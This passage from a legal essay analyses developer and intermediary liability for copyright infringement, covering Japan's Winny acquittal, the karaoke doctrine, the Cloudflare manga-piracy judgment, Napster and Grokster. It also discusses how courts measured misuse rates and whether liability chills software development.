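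The requirement of intent partly protects developers from this uncertainty, because a developer who has no idea how common infringement is cannot perceive that it is more than exceptional. The court did not settle whether she has intent if she knows the rate of infringement but honestly considers it exceptional. If knowing the rate is enough, she bears the risk of misjudging a standard that the court never defined.

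### Did the court require more than ordinary intent?

In many crimes, a person can have intent without knowing who will be affected. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd means to kill even if he does not know whom. Itayama thinks Kaneko had this general intent, because he knew that some of his many users would infringe copyright. Itayama suggests that one can read the acquittal as requiring more than general intent.

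Another reading starts from the rule that an accessory's intent must cover everything that makes his act a crime. The majority had decided that a public release was aiding only when it was highly probable that misuse would be too widespread to call exceptional, so Kaneko had to perceive and accept misuse on that scale. This required knowledge of more facts rather than a stronger form of intent. The majority's wording supports this reading. According to Kamei, Shimada points to the statement that there was not enough evidence to find the necessary awareness, and takes it to mean that there was some evidence of intent, but not enough to exclude reasonable doubt.

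The majority's reasoning is less consistent than its wording. Kamei also reports the view of Kojima, who finds the dissent more logical. Kojima points out that Kaneko could have known infringement was very probable even if he warned his users and had no wish to destroy copyright, and that he did not need accurate figures to know it. If the majority required only knowledge and acceptance, much of the evidence it cited in Kaneko's favour was irrelevant. That evidence would matter more if the law required him to want infringement, but the majority did not adopt that rule. Still, the prosecutors had to prove what he knew, and the weakness of some points in his favour does not prove it. The acquittal is easier to defend on the prosecutors' burden of proof than on the strength of his warnings.

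Ishii makes a more basic objection, that supplying a tool cannot make someone an accessory if the supplier and the offender have no communication. He argues that the offender chooses among the tools he finds, and that only psychological influence counts as a contribution to the crime. On that view the court should have acquitted Kaneko without considering how common misuse was, unless his program had encouraged the two users, and the Kyoto court had found that it did.

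Hayashi thinks the majority should have relied on Winny's usefulness. If it wanted to acquit for lack of intent, he argues, it should have put more emphasis on Kaneko's belief that the program was valuable. He would have preferred it to hold that releasing Winny was not aiding, because the program was useful enough at the time to outweigh the danger. He compares this with self-defence, where a court weighs the harm a person causes against the interest he protects.

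Kamei replies that kitchen knives are also very useful, so on Hayashi's approach a person might go free after handing one to a known murderer. This objection succeeds only if a court considers how useful knives are in general, because that particular handover carries great danger and no lawful benefit. If a program is released to the public, however, a court would have to weigh all its lawful uses against all its unlawful ones, possibly while the program was still new and nobody knew how useful it would become.

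Under this test, developers also seem to benefit from not knowing how their software is used. A developer who reads the 40 percent survey and continues to release her program risks conviction, while a competitor who never looks into how people use his may be able to deny the necessary knowledge. Kaneko's acquittal shows that a developer can know a lot about misuse without knowing enough to be guilty. Itayama, who broadly supports the decision, concedes that it will often be hard to determine whether a developer knew that misuse was more than exceptional.

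The incentive has limits, because the Japanese formula for intent does not require a developer to be certain of widespread infringement. If he leaves a survey unopened because he expects it to show such infringement, he may already perceive that it is highly probable. If he then releases a new version, he may have accepted it. American courts reach a similar result by treating willful blindness as knowledge. But the majority did not discuss deliberate ignorance, and prosecutors would have to prove what the developer expected to find. A developer who has never thought about infringement does not perceive that it is probable, and the test does not require him to investigate how people use his program, even if he could do so at little expense and then prevent much of the harm.

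## The view that whoever can prevent the harm should pay for it

A developer can be liable under civil law even without the intent that a crime requires. Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code makes people pay for harm they cause intentionally or negligently, and Article 719(2) makes those who help a wrongdoer jointly liable.

Many civil courts pay little attention to what a supplier intended. They ask whether he could control how people used his product, whether he profited from that use, and what it would have cost him to prevent the harm. Damages determine who bears a loss that has already happened, so a supplier may have to pay even if he did nothing that deserves punishment.

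### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Landes and Lichtman (2003) asked whether a company that makes photocopiers should compensate authors for unauthorised copies made on its machines. They asked the same about computer makers, internet providers and online music piracy. The economic approach is to charge whoever can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. That would normally be the users, who only have to stop infringing. But the threat of damages has little effect on users who are too expensive to sue, and then the supplier may be the one who can prevent the loss at the lowest cost among those the law can reach.

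Suppose 100,000 users of a file-sharing service each cause copyright owners a loss of $10 a year, or $1 million in total. Suing one user costs $2,000, so nobody sues. The service could run a filter for $200,000 a year that would stop 80 percent of the infringement. If it owes nothing for what its users do, it has no financial reason to run the filter. If it must pay for the losses its users cause, it will run the filter, because the filter and the remaining damages would cost it $400,000 a year, compared with $1 million in damages without the filter.

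Suppose that the filter also blocks lawful sharing worth $700,000 to users. The total cost with the filter becomes $1.1 million, so people would be better off overall without it. The service may run the filter anyway, because doing so still saves the service $600,000 and the lawful users bear the loss. If the service earns only $300,000 a year, it will close, however much its lawful users value it.

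A negligence rule partly solves this problem by making the service liable only for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. In the first version of the example, the service has to run the filter but owes nothing for the infringement that gets through. In the second, the filter costs $900,000 in all and prevents $800,000 of harm, so the service need not run it. But a court must estimate these figures, and the value of lawful use is usually the hardest.

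Posner's exception in the Aimster case for disproportionately costly precautions rests on a similar idea. In *Grokster* the lack of a filter was only evidence of purpose, but on the economic view, failing to run a cheap and effective filter would itself be the fault. Ten scholars, including Arrow, Ayres, Landes and Lichtman, filed a brief in that case on the economics of the dispute. Lemley and Reese (2004), in *Reducing Digital Copyright Infringement Without Restricting Innovation*, were more worried about how suits against suppliers would affect dual-use technologies.

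### The karaoke doctrine

Japanese courts were making suppliers pay well before file sharing existed. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled against a karaoke bar called Club Cat's Eye, which had not paid for the music its customers sang. The customers were not infringing, because they were not singing for profit, so the bar could not be liable for helping them infringe. The Court instead treated the singing as the bar's own performance, because the bar's staff worked the machine and encouraged customers to sing from the songs it stocked, and the singing brought in business.

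This reasoning became known as the karaoke doctrine. Under it, a business that controls an act and profits from it counts as having performed it. The doctrine also helps copyright owners obtain orders to stop the business, because Japanese courts are more reluctant to grant such orders against someone who merely helps an infringer.

The File Rogue case extended the doctrine to file sharing. Users exchanged music files directly with each other, but the company's central server kept the list of who had which files. In an interim judgment of January 2003, the Tokyo District Court considered the nature of the service, the company's control over its users' acts and its profit from them, and held that the company itself had infringed. The Tokyo High Court agreed in March 2005, saying that the service was by its nature likely to cause a particular kind of infringement, and that the company had expected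 this, encouraged it and stood to gain from it.

Matsumoto thinks the company had little control over the file-sharing and profited little from it. Users needed the server to find files, but the company did not choose what they exchanged, and it charged them nothing. He also points out that File Rogue's users, unlike the bar's customers, were infringing copyright. A court could therefore have held the company jointly liable for helping them, without treating it as if it had done the copying itself. The objection is strong, especially because infringement is also a crime, so a broad reading of who infringes may expose more people to prosecution.

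Courts took the karaoke doctrine further in cases against other internet services. *日本のイノベーションを阻んだ時代遅れの著作権法解釈* (Kidokoro [城所], 2023), which blames outdated copyright rulings for holding back Japanese innovation, lists services that lost under the doctrine, including MYUTA, which let people upload their music to a server and download it to their own devices. The least-cost argument gives little support to that result. It is about who should prevent an assumed harm, whereas the karaoke doctrine can turn an otherwise lawful private act into an infringement because a business is involved. In 2022 the Supreme Court showed more restraint and ruled that music schools were not performing the pieces their pupils played in lessons.

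### The memory card and the leased karaoke machine

In two decisions of 2001, the Supreme Court made suppliers pay for infringements without treating them as the people who had committed them.

The first, on February 13, concerned *Tokimeki Memorial*, a dating game in which the player's choices change the hero's scores, which determine how the story develops. A company imported and sold memory cards with data that gave the hero scores he could not normally reach. The Court held that playing with the card altered the story and infringed the author's right to keep the work intact. The company had to pay damages because it had sold cards that served only to alter the game, intending buyers to use them for that purpose.

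On March 2 the Court decided a case about a company that leased karaoke machines to bars. It held that the company had to do more than tell a bar to get a music licence. Before handing over a machine, it also had to check that the bar had obtained or applied for one. A machine in a bar without a licence was very likely to be used for infringement, and it was well known that many bars had none. The company made its money from leasing these machines, and it could easily find out whether a customer had a licence.

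The second decision fits the economic argument almost exactly. Asking one question before each delivery costs far less than sending inspectors to the bars afterwards, and it does not stop any licensed bar from getting a machine. The memory-card decision depends more on purpose and on the lack of any lawful use, so it is less helpful to someone suing the maker of a dual-use tool.

### What platforms had to do before 2025

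Online platforms have generally done better in Japanese courts. The lawyer Matsuo (松尾, 2026), in *コンテンツ・デリバリー・ネットワークサービス（CDNサービス）を提供する事業者が…*, reviews ten suits over what other people did on a platform. The platform won nine and lost the tenth largely because of its own conduct.

Some of these rulings nevertheless recognised duties to prevent harm. In 2008 the Nagoya District Court held that an auction site owed its users a system without defects. The extent of this duty depended on the available technology, the cost and effect of each measure, and how convenient the site would remain for users. The site won because it had given adequate warnings about fraud. In 2012 the Intellectual Property High Court said that an online shopping mall could be liable for a shop's trademark infringement if the mall managed the shops, took fees from them and failed to remove the infringing page within a reasonable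 time after it knew or should have known of the infringement. The mall in that case was not liable because it had acted within eight days.

In a 2022 case, the Intellectual Property High Court was less lenient towards companies that had placed advertisements on a site offering pirated manga. It held that they had negligently aided the infringement by supplying the advertisements and paying the site for them. The companies had no control over what the site published, but they could have stopped financing it.

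### The judgment against Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an American company, runs a content delivery network, a system of servers that keep temporary copies of websites' files and send them to readers nearby. The operator of two manga piracy sites used this network. According to the Tokyo District Court, one survey found 4,082 titles offered free, and at their peak the sites together drew more than 300 million visits a month. Cloudflare stated on its website that its copies met 95 to 99 percent of requests for sites of this type. Cloudflare's servers also hid the network address of the operator's server.

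Four publishers each warned Cloudflare about one manga: Shogakukan in April 2020, Shueisha in December 2020, and Kadokawa and Kodansha in November 2021. They also obtained US court orders for details of the two sites' operator. The only address Cloudflare held for one site was "Vietnam", and the only one it held for the other was a beer warehouse unconnected to the operator. Cloudflare stopped storing copies of one site's files in February 2021, but didn't stop storing the other's until March 2022, a month after the publishers sued. It ended its service to both sites later that month.

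The publishers mainly argued that Cloudflare itself had sent the manga to the public, but the court rejected this in its judgment of November 19, 2025. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, the sender is whoever feeds the work into the automatic system. Here that was the site operator, who had loaded the files and arranged for Cloudflare's servers to deliver them, so owning and managing the servers did not make Cloudflare the infringer.

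The publishers won on their alternative argument, that Cloudflare had negligently aided the operator. The court found that Cloudflare had made it possible to distribute manga on a huge scale. It also inferred that Cloudflare had not checked who the operator was, which left him with little fear of being sued even if a court ordered Cloudflare to disclose his details. The notices linked to pages labelled "Raw-Free", a sign of pirated manga, and anyone who looked could see thousands of titles available for free. The court allowed Cloudflare one month after each notice to investigate and end its service, and held it liable for what happened after that.

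Cloudflare objected that people often abuse such notices, and that ending the service would cut off thousands of titles the four publishers had not complained about. It added that the operator could still send the manga from his own server. The judges replied that the other titles were unlikely to be licensed, and that a large catalogue drew readers to the four manga in the case. They counted the operator's server in the publishers' favour, because he could still publish from it if Cloudflare ended the service.

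That last answer makes the damages harder to justify, because if the operator could have carried on alone, some of the reading would have happened without Cloudflare. But one server could hardly have handled the same traffic, so the court had good reason to think Cloudflare greatly increased the harm.

The court calculated the loss from the number of chapters people read. For *One Piece*, it started with about 2.7 billion visits to the sites between January 2021 and February 2022 and assumed five chapters a visit. It counted 0.831 percent of those chapters as *One Piece*, which was the manga's share of the chapters on offer. It then took off a fifth for re-reading and multiplied the result by 24 yen, which was 80 percent of the usual price of a chapter. This gives about 2.2 billion yen, before lawyers' fees. The loss for all four manga came to about 3.6 billion yen, but the publishers had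 sued for only part of it, so the court ordered Cloudflare to pay about 500 million yen, as Shueisha's *Victory Against Cloudflare, Inc.* (2025) explains.

Cloudflare asked the judges to reduce the damages, arguing that its part in the infringement was limited, but they refused. Someone who aids a civil wrong may have to pay for all the resulting loss, whereas a criminal accessory gets a lighter sentence.

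Matsuo questions whether this was negligence. He suggests that if Cloudflare had a duty to stop and knowingly carried on, it broke that duty on purpose. The court may instead have meant that Cloudflare was careless in failing to recognise the infringement. The difference matters for other suppliers because the second reading also covers a company that never opens the complaints it receives.

Ebata (2026), in *"Don't Aid pirates"*, expects that the judgment would not automatically extend to networks that check their customers' identities. Shueisha says many of Cloudflare's competitors do so, which suggests the precaution is affordable. But the court did not assess the burden such checks would place on Cloudflare's lawful customers, and the duty it imposed was to end the service after a notice.

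Cloudflare has appealed. In its brief, filed in February 2026, it argued that neutral infrastructure should not be responsible for what others publish (Sekiguchi, 2026, *Cloudflare files Japan appeal brief in landmark manga-piracy case*). It had won a similar dispute in California. In a presentation to a Japanese ministry, Cloudflare (2022) quoted the American judge's remark that its security services made no difference to a person visiting an infringing site. The Tokyo judges instead considered the site's operator, for whom the services made a considerable difference.

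In 2026, a Chinese court reached a result close to Tokyo's. Xunlei, a download service, had let users play a pirated television series smoothly and used the feature to sell memberships. According to Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *爱奇艺诉迅雷盗播《我是刑警》案终审维持786万元赔偿 法院明确技术中立不能免责* (2026), the appeal court decided that Xunlei had aided the infringement rather than committed it, but upheld the award of 7.86 million yuan. Xunlei had done too little about repeated complaints.

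Japanese courts still do not hold platforms liable for everything their users do. In November 2026, a Tokyo court dismissed a suit against Meta over fake advertisements (Nippon.com, *Tokyo Court Dismisses Suit against Meta over Fake Ads*, 2026).

### Napster's index

American vicarious liability also depends on control and profit. *Indirect Infringement*, a textbook chapter published by CALI, traces it to the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. In a 1963 case, a separate business sold counterfeit records inside a chain of department stores. The chain did not employ the seller, but it could supervise the sales and took a share of the proceeds, so the court made it pay regardless of whether it knew the records were counterfeit.

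In February 2001 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Napster. The company had reserved the right to refuse service and close accounts, and it could search the index on its server for the names of copyrighted songs. Napster still had little income, but its future revenue depended on attracting more users, and the infringing music attracted them. The court held that the record companies would probably succeed on their claim of vicarious liability, and that the *Sony* rule is no defence to such a claim.

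Matsumoto notes that the American rule closely resembles the karaoke doctrine. Courts applying the American rule are more open about their reasoning, because they still treat the user as the principal infringer and explain why someone else must also pay. But the rule gives companies a reason to avoid having control. Napster was liable partly because it kept an index. If courts count only the control a supplier has kept, a supplier can escape liability by designing a system that nobody can supervise. A court that took the economic argument seriously would also ask what it would have cost to design the system differently.

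The profit requirement has a similar weakness. A supplier who profits from misuse often has the money for precautions and a reason to tolerate the misuse, but he may not be able to prevent it cheaply. Cox escaped vicarious liability because it charged a flat fee, although it could have disconnected subscribers it knew were infringing.

### Software under the EU's new product rules

The European Union has made a similar choice for injuries and damaged property. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 and due to apply in December 2026, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use.

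A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, that was within its control. It also cannot reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the damage, so a company whose defective software lets a hacker in may have to pay the victim in full.

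The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes code on a website is not liable under it. If a company builds that code into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defects. Software given away for free can still count as commercial if a company collects users' personal data in return. These rules put the cost of defects on businesses, which can insure against it and include it in their prices.

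The directive would not have helped the copyright owners in the Winny case, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not businesses for lost sales. It also applies only to products put on the market in the course of business. Winny was not open source, but Kaneko did not supply it commercially.

### Could Kaneko have prevented the harm?

Kaneko meets neither the test of control nor the test of profit. He kept no index, could not close an account and earned nothing from Winny. Unlike the leasing company, which could check a bar's licence, he could not check whether his users had permission to share their files. No copyright owner had sent him a notice before September 2003, and a notice would have been of little use because he could not cut off the person it named. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers is more like Cloudflare, while one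 that publishes the model for anyone to run is more like Kaneko.

He could, however, have stopped releasing new versions. Stopping would have cost him no money, though it would have ended his experiment and deprived lawful users of improvements. It would also have prevented little infringement, because earlier versions were already in circulation and the two users could have shared their files with one of those or with WinMX. On the economic view, a court should count only the infringement that stopping would have prevented, not everything people did with Winny.

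The argument against Kaneko is stronger if a court looks at Winny's design. He chose to build a network without a central server and made it hard to see where files came from. Both choices made it more expensive to pursue the users, which is the usual reason for turning to the supplier. The Tokyo court counted the site operator's anonymity against Cloudflare for much the same reason. But Cloudflare could have asked its customers who they were without changing what its network did, whereas Kaneko was trying to test a network that was anonymous and had no central server.

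Matsumoto discusses a proposal by the law professor Miyawaki (宮脇) to extend the memory-card ruling to Winny. If nearly all users were infringing, a court could treat the program as if it had been made for infringement, then decide whether the developer's state of mind was bad enough to justify damages. Miyawaki would set that standard very high to avoid frightening other developers. Matsumoto thinks Kaneko would have had to pay under this approach, but that is doubtful because the 40 percent estimate the judges later used is far from nearly all. Matsumoto would prefer to hold Kaneko liable as someone who helped the infringers.

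Kaneko's acquittal would not have protected him in a civil suit. A copyright owner alleging negligence would only have had to show that he should have known how widespread infringement was, and the magazine reports he had read would have helped to prove that. It would have been harder to show that he had a duty to stop and that stopping would have reduced the infringement.

This last difficulty may explain Otani's remark that Winny's weak contribution might leave Kaneko owing no damages. The remark is surprising from a judge who would have convicted him, since civil liability is usually easier to establish than guilt. Cloudflare's limited role did not even reduce the damages it owed, but its servers had delivered the manga to readers, and it could have stopped the delivery. Kaneko's part in the two users' infringements, by contrast, ended when they downloaded his program.

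## How much misuse is too much, and how courts measured it

Nobody knows what share of Winny's use was unlawful in September 2003. The Supreme Court of Japan found no evidence that showed it accurately, and the judges had to work from surveys done between seven months and four years later. They needed an estimate because both the majority and Justice Otani made a developer's liability depend partly on how common infringement was. The surveys' estimates of the unlawful share varied from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

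### What the surveys of files counted

The highest figures came from people's own reports of what they had downloaded. In April 2004, ACCS, a Japanese association that protects software copyright, and RIAJ, the record industry's association, surveyed 23,707 internet users online. According to their report, *2004年ファイル交換ソフト利用実態調査結果の概要* (2004), respondents could name up to three files they had recently downloaded, and the surveyors judged from the names whether each file was a copyrighted work shared without permission. They judged that 92 percent of the music files and 94 percent of the video files were. The Kyoto court relied on these figures and on a similar figure of 87 percent for software.

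The survey covered file sharing in general, and 68 percent of the music downloads it recorded came through WinMX, against 26 percent through Winny. Respondents also chose which files to name, and they may have been less willing to name adult films, the kind of video that current users downloaded most, than pop songs. The survey counted downloads, which were lawful for private use at the time, while the two Winny users in Kaneko's case were convicted of making files available. Only 37.9 percent of current users said they had ever shared a file, though some Winny users may not have realised that the program shared their downloads.

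Tatsuo Tanaka, an associate professor of economics at Keio University, gave the Osaka High Court a lower figure from a 2005 study. About 40 percent of the 1.2 million Winny files it covered were straight copies of commercial works such as music CDs and film DVDs. The Supreme Court adopted this estimate, which is best read as a minimum because it leaves out anything that was not a straight copy of a product on sale, presumably including recordings of television programmes.

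ACCS, RIAJ and a film copyright association carried out the third survey in September 2007 and described it in *ファイル交換ソフト利用実態クローリング調査概要* (2007). Over 24 hours their crawler, a program that explores a network and records what it finds, collected 146 million keys, which are Winny's records of files. The surveyors removed duplicates, drew 20,000 keys at random and classified them by file name. They judged that 51.4 percent were copyrighted works, and that 92.5 percent of those works were on the network without permission. By these figures, just under 48 percent of the sample was unauthorized copyrighted work. Otani rounded the two percentages to about 50 and 90, which gives 45 percent.

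The remaining 48.6 percent of the sample consisted of adult material, fan-made works and other files whose ownership the surveyors could not establish, so the survey does not show whether sharing them was lawful. Among the works they did identify, the surveyors found only 0.4 percent, or about 0.2 percent of the whole sample, that were shared with permission or did not need it. The survey is therefore consistent with an unlawful share between 48 percent and nearly 100 percent.

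The lower figure can be misleading. In the same survey, it was only about 21 percent for WinMX, mainly because 62.3 percent of the WinMX files had foreign-language names and the surveyors did not establish who owned them. The low result is not evidence that WinMX users were more law-abiding.

Shimada considered it important that the Kyoto court worked with a figure above 90 percent and the High Court with about 40 percent. Morita objected that the 2007 survey could not be compared with the one from 2004, because infringement would naturally have fallen after Kaneko's conviction. But in both surveys, roughly nine in ten of the files the surveyors could identify appeared to be unauthorised. The 2007 figure is lower mainly because it is a share of all files, including those nobody could classify.

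### How many people infringed with Winny

Otani also wanted to show that a great many people were infringing. He cited a survey in which about 3 percent of internet users used file-sharing programs, and about a third of those mainly used Winny. Japan had slightly more than 30 million internet users at the time, so about 900,000 people used file-sharing programs and about 300,000 mainly used Winny. If 40 percent of those Winny users infringed, there were about 120,000 infringing users.

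The calculation assumes that people who answer online questionnaires are typical of internet users and answer truthfully. It leaves out anyone who used Winny but preferred another program. It also assumes that the survey's proportions already applied in September 2003, although they apparently came from RIAJ's *2006年ファイル交換ソフト利用実態調査結果の概要* (2006), which reported on a June 2006 survey. Otani acknowledged that some of the data dated from 2006, and said the estimate had to be reduced somewhat because file sharing had grown since the events.

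Earlier surveys allow a rough check of Otani's estimate of the number of Winny users. In January 2003 there were an estimated 986,000 current file-sharers, and 22.8 percent of those surveyed had used Winny. In April 2004 the estimate was 949,000, and 40.3 percent mainly used Winny. These figures imply about 225,000 Winny users in 2003 and 382,000 in 2004. If 40 percent infringed, there were about 90,000 infringers in 2003 and 153,000 in 2004. Otani's evidence falls between the two, so his estimate is reasonable even though it partly rests on later data.

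Such totals also depend on the figure used for the number of internet users. RIAJ (2005) found that 2.7 percent of respondents were current file-sharers, almost the same as the year before, but its estimate of the total number of file-sharers rose by a third, to 1.27 million. The estimate rose because RIAJ multiplied the percentage by 47.2 million internet contracts, whereas the 2004 calculation used 33.9 million internet users.

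### Files, people and downloads

The weakest assumption is that if 40 percent of files are unlawful, 40 percent of users are infringing. Suppose 10 people each offer 36 unlawful files, and 90 people each offer 6 lawful ones. Of the 900 files, 360 are unlawful, which is 40 percent, but only 10 percent of the people are infringing. If instead all 100 people offer 9 files each, and the 360 unlawful files are spread among all of them, 40 percent of the files are still unlawful, but every user is infringing.

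The majority used the share of unlawful files in a test about the share of infringing users, and did not comment on the difference. Otani made the same substitution but acknowledged it. The surveys can't show how far this distorted the result. Winny's design suggests that the share of infringing users was higher than the share of unlawful files, because anyone who downloaded even one commercial film then offered it to others. The court did not say whether one such film is enough to make someone an infringer under its test.

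Counting downloads gives a different result from counting the files on offer. A new film that 10,000 people download and a lawful recording that nobody downloads are each one file on offer, but the film accounts for 10,000 downloads. The high figures from 2004 and the lower ones from 2005 and 2007 could therefore all have been true of the same network, if people mostly downloaded commercial works. Measuring the amount of data would give films more weight. A 700-megabyte film counts as one file but takes up as much of the network's capacity as 700 out-of-copyright books of one megabyte each.

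In *SOFTIC Yゼミ３回目発表原稿（高裁担当）*, a set of seminar notes on the Osaka High Court's judgment, Fukuda (福田) raised a similar difficulty with the court's rule against recommending software mainly for unlawful use, which is how to decide what counts as the main use. He suggested that the court may have meant the use the developer announced, since it dealt with actual use separately. On that reading, the court would not have needed a survey.

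### The figures in American courts

The American courts had figures of their own, which also measured different things.

| Case | Figure | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (1984) | 75 percent | Owners who used their recorders for time-shifting at least half the time | The studios' survey of owners |
| *Sony* (1984) | About 9 percent | Recordings of the kinds of programme whose owners did not object | Survey of owners |
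| Napster (2001) | Up to 87 percent | Files on the service that might be copyrighted | The record companies' expert |
| *Grokster* (2005) | Nearly 90 percent | Files on the network Grokster used that were copyrighted | A statistician hired by the copyright owners |
| Winny, Kyoto (2006) | 92 percent of music, 94 percent of video | Recent downloads through any program | Survey of internet users |
| Winny, Supreme Court (2011) | About 40 percent | Files on the network that were straight copies of commercial works | Tanaka's study |

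The two *Sony* figures show that a misuse rate can depend on the law as much as on the facts. If the court had not ruled time-shifting lawful, the lawful share might have been little more than the 9 percent of recordings that nobody objected to.

In *Grokster*, six justices split three to three over much the same evidence. Justice Stephen Breyer's group thought that if about a tenth of the files were lawful, the programs were protected, because the authorised share in *Sony*, 9 percent, had been similar. Justice Ginsburg's group thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to settle the point in the companies' favour. Breyer's comparison is doubtful, because the 9 percent left out the unauthorised time-shifting that the Court had held lawful. With time-shifting included, most use of the recorder in *Sony* was lawful, unlike most use of Grokster.

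The *Grokster* figure in the table counted every copyrighted work, while Tanaka's counted only straight copies of commercial ones, so the table doesn't show that Winny's users were less than half as likely to infringe as Grokster's. Among the works that surveyors could identify, the infringement rate on Winny in 2007 was about as high as the rates in the American cases.

### Existence, share and total number

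Even with perfect figures, a court would have to decide which question to ask. It can ask whether a tool has any real lawful use, what share of its use is unlawful, or how many unlawful acts people commit with it. Three hypothetical programs show how much the answers can differ.

| Program | Transfers a year | Unlawful transfers | Unlawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 percent |
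| B | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90 percent |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |

If a court asks whether a program has any lawful uses, only C's maker is at risk of liability, because even B has 2,000 lawful transfers a year. If the court looks at the share of transfers that are unlawful, B's maker is at risk too, and A's is the safest of the three. But if it counts unlawful transfers, A is the worst, with more than a hundred times as many as B and C together.

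The *Sony* test depends mainly on whether lawful uses exist, although the word "substantial" makes their amount matter somewhat. It protects lawful users well but does little to measure the harm. The share of use that is unlawful is the best guide to what a developer can expect of the next person who downloads the program, so it suits a rule based on what the developer knew. The total amount of unlawful use comes closest to measuring the copyright owners' loss. But if liability depended on that total alone, it would fall mainly on the makers of popular programs, and a court would judge A's maker by the program's 2 million unlawful transfers without considering its 98 million lawful ones.

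Otani used both the share and the total. He pointed out that 40 percent of Tanaka's sample meant some 400,000 unlawful copies (the exact product is 480,000), which he thought could not be called exceptional. But the total cannot show whether infringement was exceptional, because that is a question about proportion and the total depends on the size of the sample.

None of the three measures shows how much infringement a program adds, since some of its users would otherwise have infringed with another one.

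### When nobody has measured the misuse

In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, so the lack of reliable figures for 2003 should have counted in Kaneko's favour. The majority nevertheless inferred from the later evidence that about 40 percent of the files had been unlawful, and acquitted him only because the prosecution had not proved his intent.

The inference is defensible because infringement was probably at least as common in 2003. The proportion of current users of all file-sharing programs who said they had ever uploaded a file fell from 45.1 percent in January 2003 to 32.6 percent in June 2006. The arrests and Kaneko's own prosecution also gave people reasons to stop. But the same method would be unfair to a developer whose program attracted most of its infringers after its release. If 5 percent of the files were unlawful when she released it and 40 percent were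 two years later, a survey from the second date would make her first release look far more dangerous than it was. A court that relies on later figures should also ask whether misuse was rising or falling.

In a civil case, a court could place the risk on whoever was best able to measure the misuse. In the Aimster case, the lack of any evidence of lawful use counted against the service. Kaneko could have made a rough estimate himself, since his own computer received keys with the names of files on the network. Others were already measuring the network. *インターネットの「P2P」を理解する*, a guide by the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA), describes a count of WinMX and Winny nodes in June 2003, made with an earlier version of the crawler that the copyright associations used in 2007. Measuring what people transferred was harder. Kawashima and Ohzahata (川島 and 大坐畠, 2006), in *2006 Fiscal Year Annual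 Research Report*, wrote that Winny's traffic had until then been difficult to identify. To identify it, they had decoy nodes join the network and collect the addresses of other nodes.

A list of file names does not show who had permission to share them, though, and copyright owners know much more about that than a programmer does. It would be reasonable to expect a developer who can easily collect a sample to do so, and to expect the copyright owners to show which of the files infringe their rights. Even with a crawler and a random sample, however, the associations could not establish the rights in almost half the files in 2007. The share of files counted as infringing in that survey is 48 percent if the copyright owners must prove that each file is unlawful, and nearly 100 percent if the developer must prove that each file is lawful.

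## Whether liability deters useful software, and whether pursuing users works

People who oppose liability for toolmakers usually argue that punishing one maker deters other developers from useful work, and that the authorities can protect copyright well enough by acting against infringers. If both claims are true, there is little reason to hold a maker liable. But if acting against infringers does not protect copyright well enough, protecting developers means accepting some infringement that nobody will stop.

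### Developers after Winny

The Supreme Court of Japan raised the threshold for liability partly to avoid "an excessive chilling effect" on software development, in which developers give up lawful work for fear of breaking the law. The majority cited no evidence that the prosecution had deterred anyone, but it did not need any, because a court can reject a broad reading of a criminal statute on the ground that it would frighten law-abiding people. The qualifier "excessive" is necessary because any rule that sometimes punishes developers will deter a few of them.

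A higher threshold helps a developer only at the end of a case, though. Techdirt's *Japanese Supreme Court Says Developer Of File Sharing Software Not Guilty* argued that years in court would deter people from writing such programs even if they expected to win.

Developers were certainly worried. In March 2007, after a talk by Kaneko's lawyer Dan, members of the WIDE research group set up a working group to defend the freedom of engineers and researchers. In a draft statement, they rejected the Kyoto verdict because they thought it took away engineers' freedom to create and held back innovation. This doesn't show which projects, if any, engineers dropped out of fear.

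Kidokoro writes that developers stopped working on anything in copyright's grey areas, that professors advised researchers to publish abroad, and that research institutes reportedly could no longer get funding for peer-to-peer work. He suggests that Japan might otherwise have become a leading IT country. He gives no names, dates or amounts to support these claims, and no count of Japanese projects or papers before and after the arrest.

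Kidokoro's examples of what Japan lost are not convincing. Skype and Apple's online music store both opened in 2003, before the police first visited Kaneko. YouTube doesn't use peer-to-peer technology, as Kidokoro acknowledges. The messaging service LINE started in Japan in 2011, while the prosecutors' final appeal was pending. Kidokoro also says that Kaneko could not develop new peer-to-peer technology during the trial, but Kaneko continued to work in the field.

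Kidokoro's statistics are too general to show whether liability deters useful software. Japan had 32 of the world's 50 most valuable companies in 1989 and one in 2019, but five of its seven companies in the 1989 top ten were financial firms. He also compares economic growth in 2021, when Japan grew by 1.62 percent and eight countries with a "fair use" exception to copyright grew by between 3.13 and 8.19 percent. One year of growth during the pandemic recovery is almost no evidence about the effect of copyright law. Fair use also concerns whether copying is lawful, not whether a toolmaker is responsible for someone else's unlawful copying. His case about fair use itself is stronger, because American companies were running image search services in the 1990s and Japan did not clearly legalise them until 2010.

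The prosecution did not stop people from writing programs like Winny. A developer calling himself "File Warehouse" released a successor, Share, in 2004, and another pseudonymous developer released Perfect Dark in 2006. A university researcher has more to lose from a prosecution than someone the police can't identify. The case may therefore have deterred the more responsible developers and left such programs to people who were harder to identify, but no one has counted the projects that were never started.

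### Investors after Napster

The American evidence is more systematic. In 2011 and 2012 the law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record companies and venture capital firms. According to Copyright Evidence's summary of the study, *Carrier (2012)*, he concluded that the ruling against Napster had reduced innovation, driven peer-to-peer services underground and turned digital music into a "wasteland" for venture capital.

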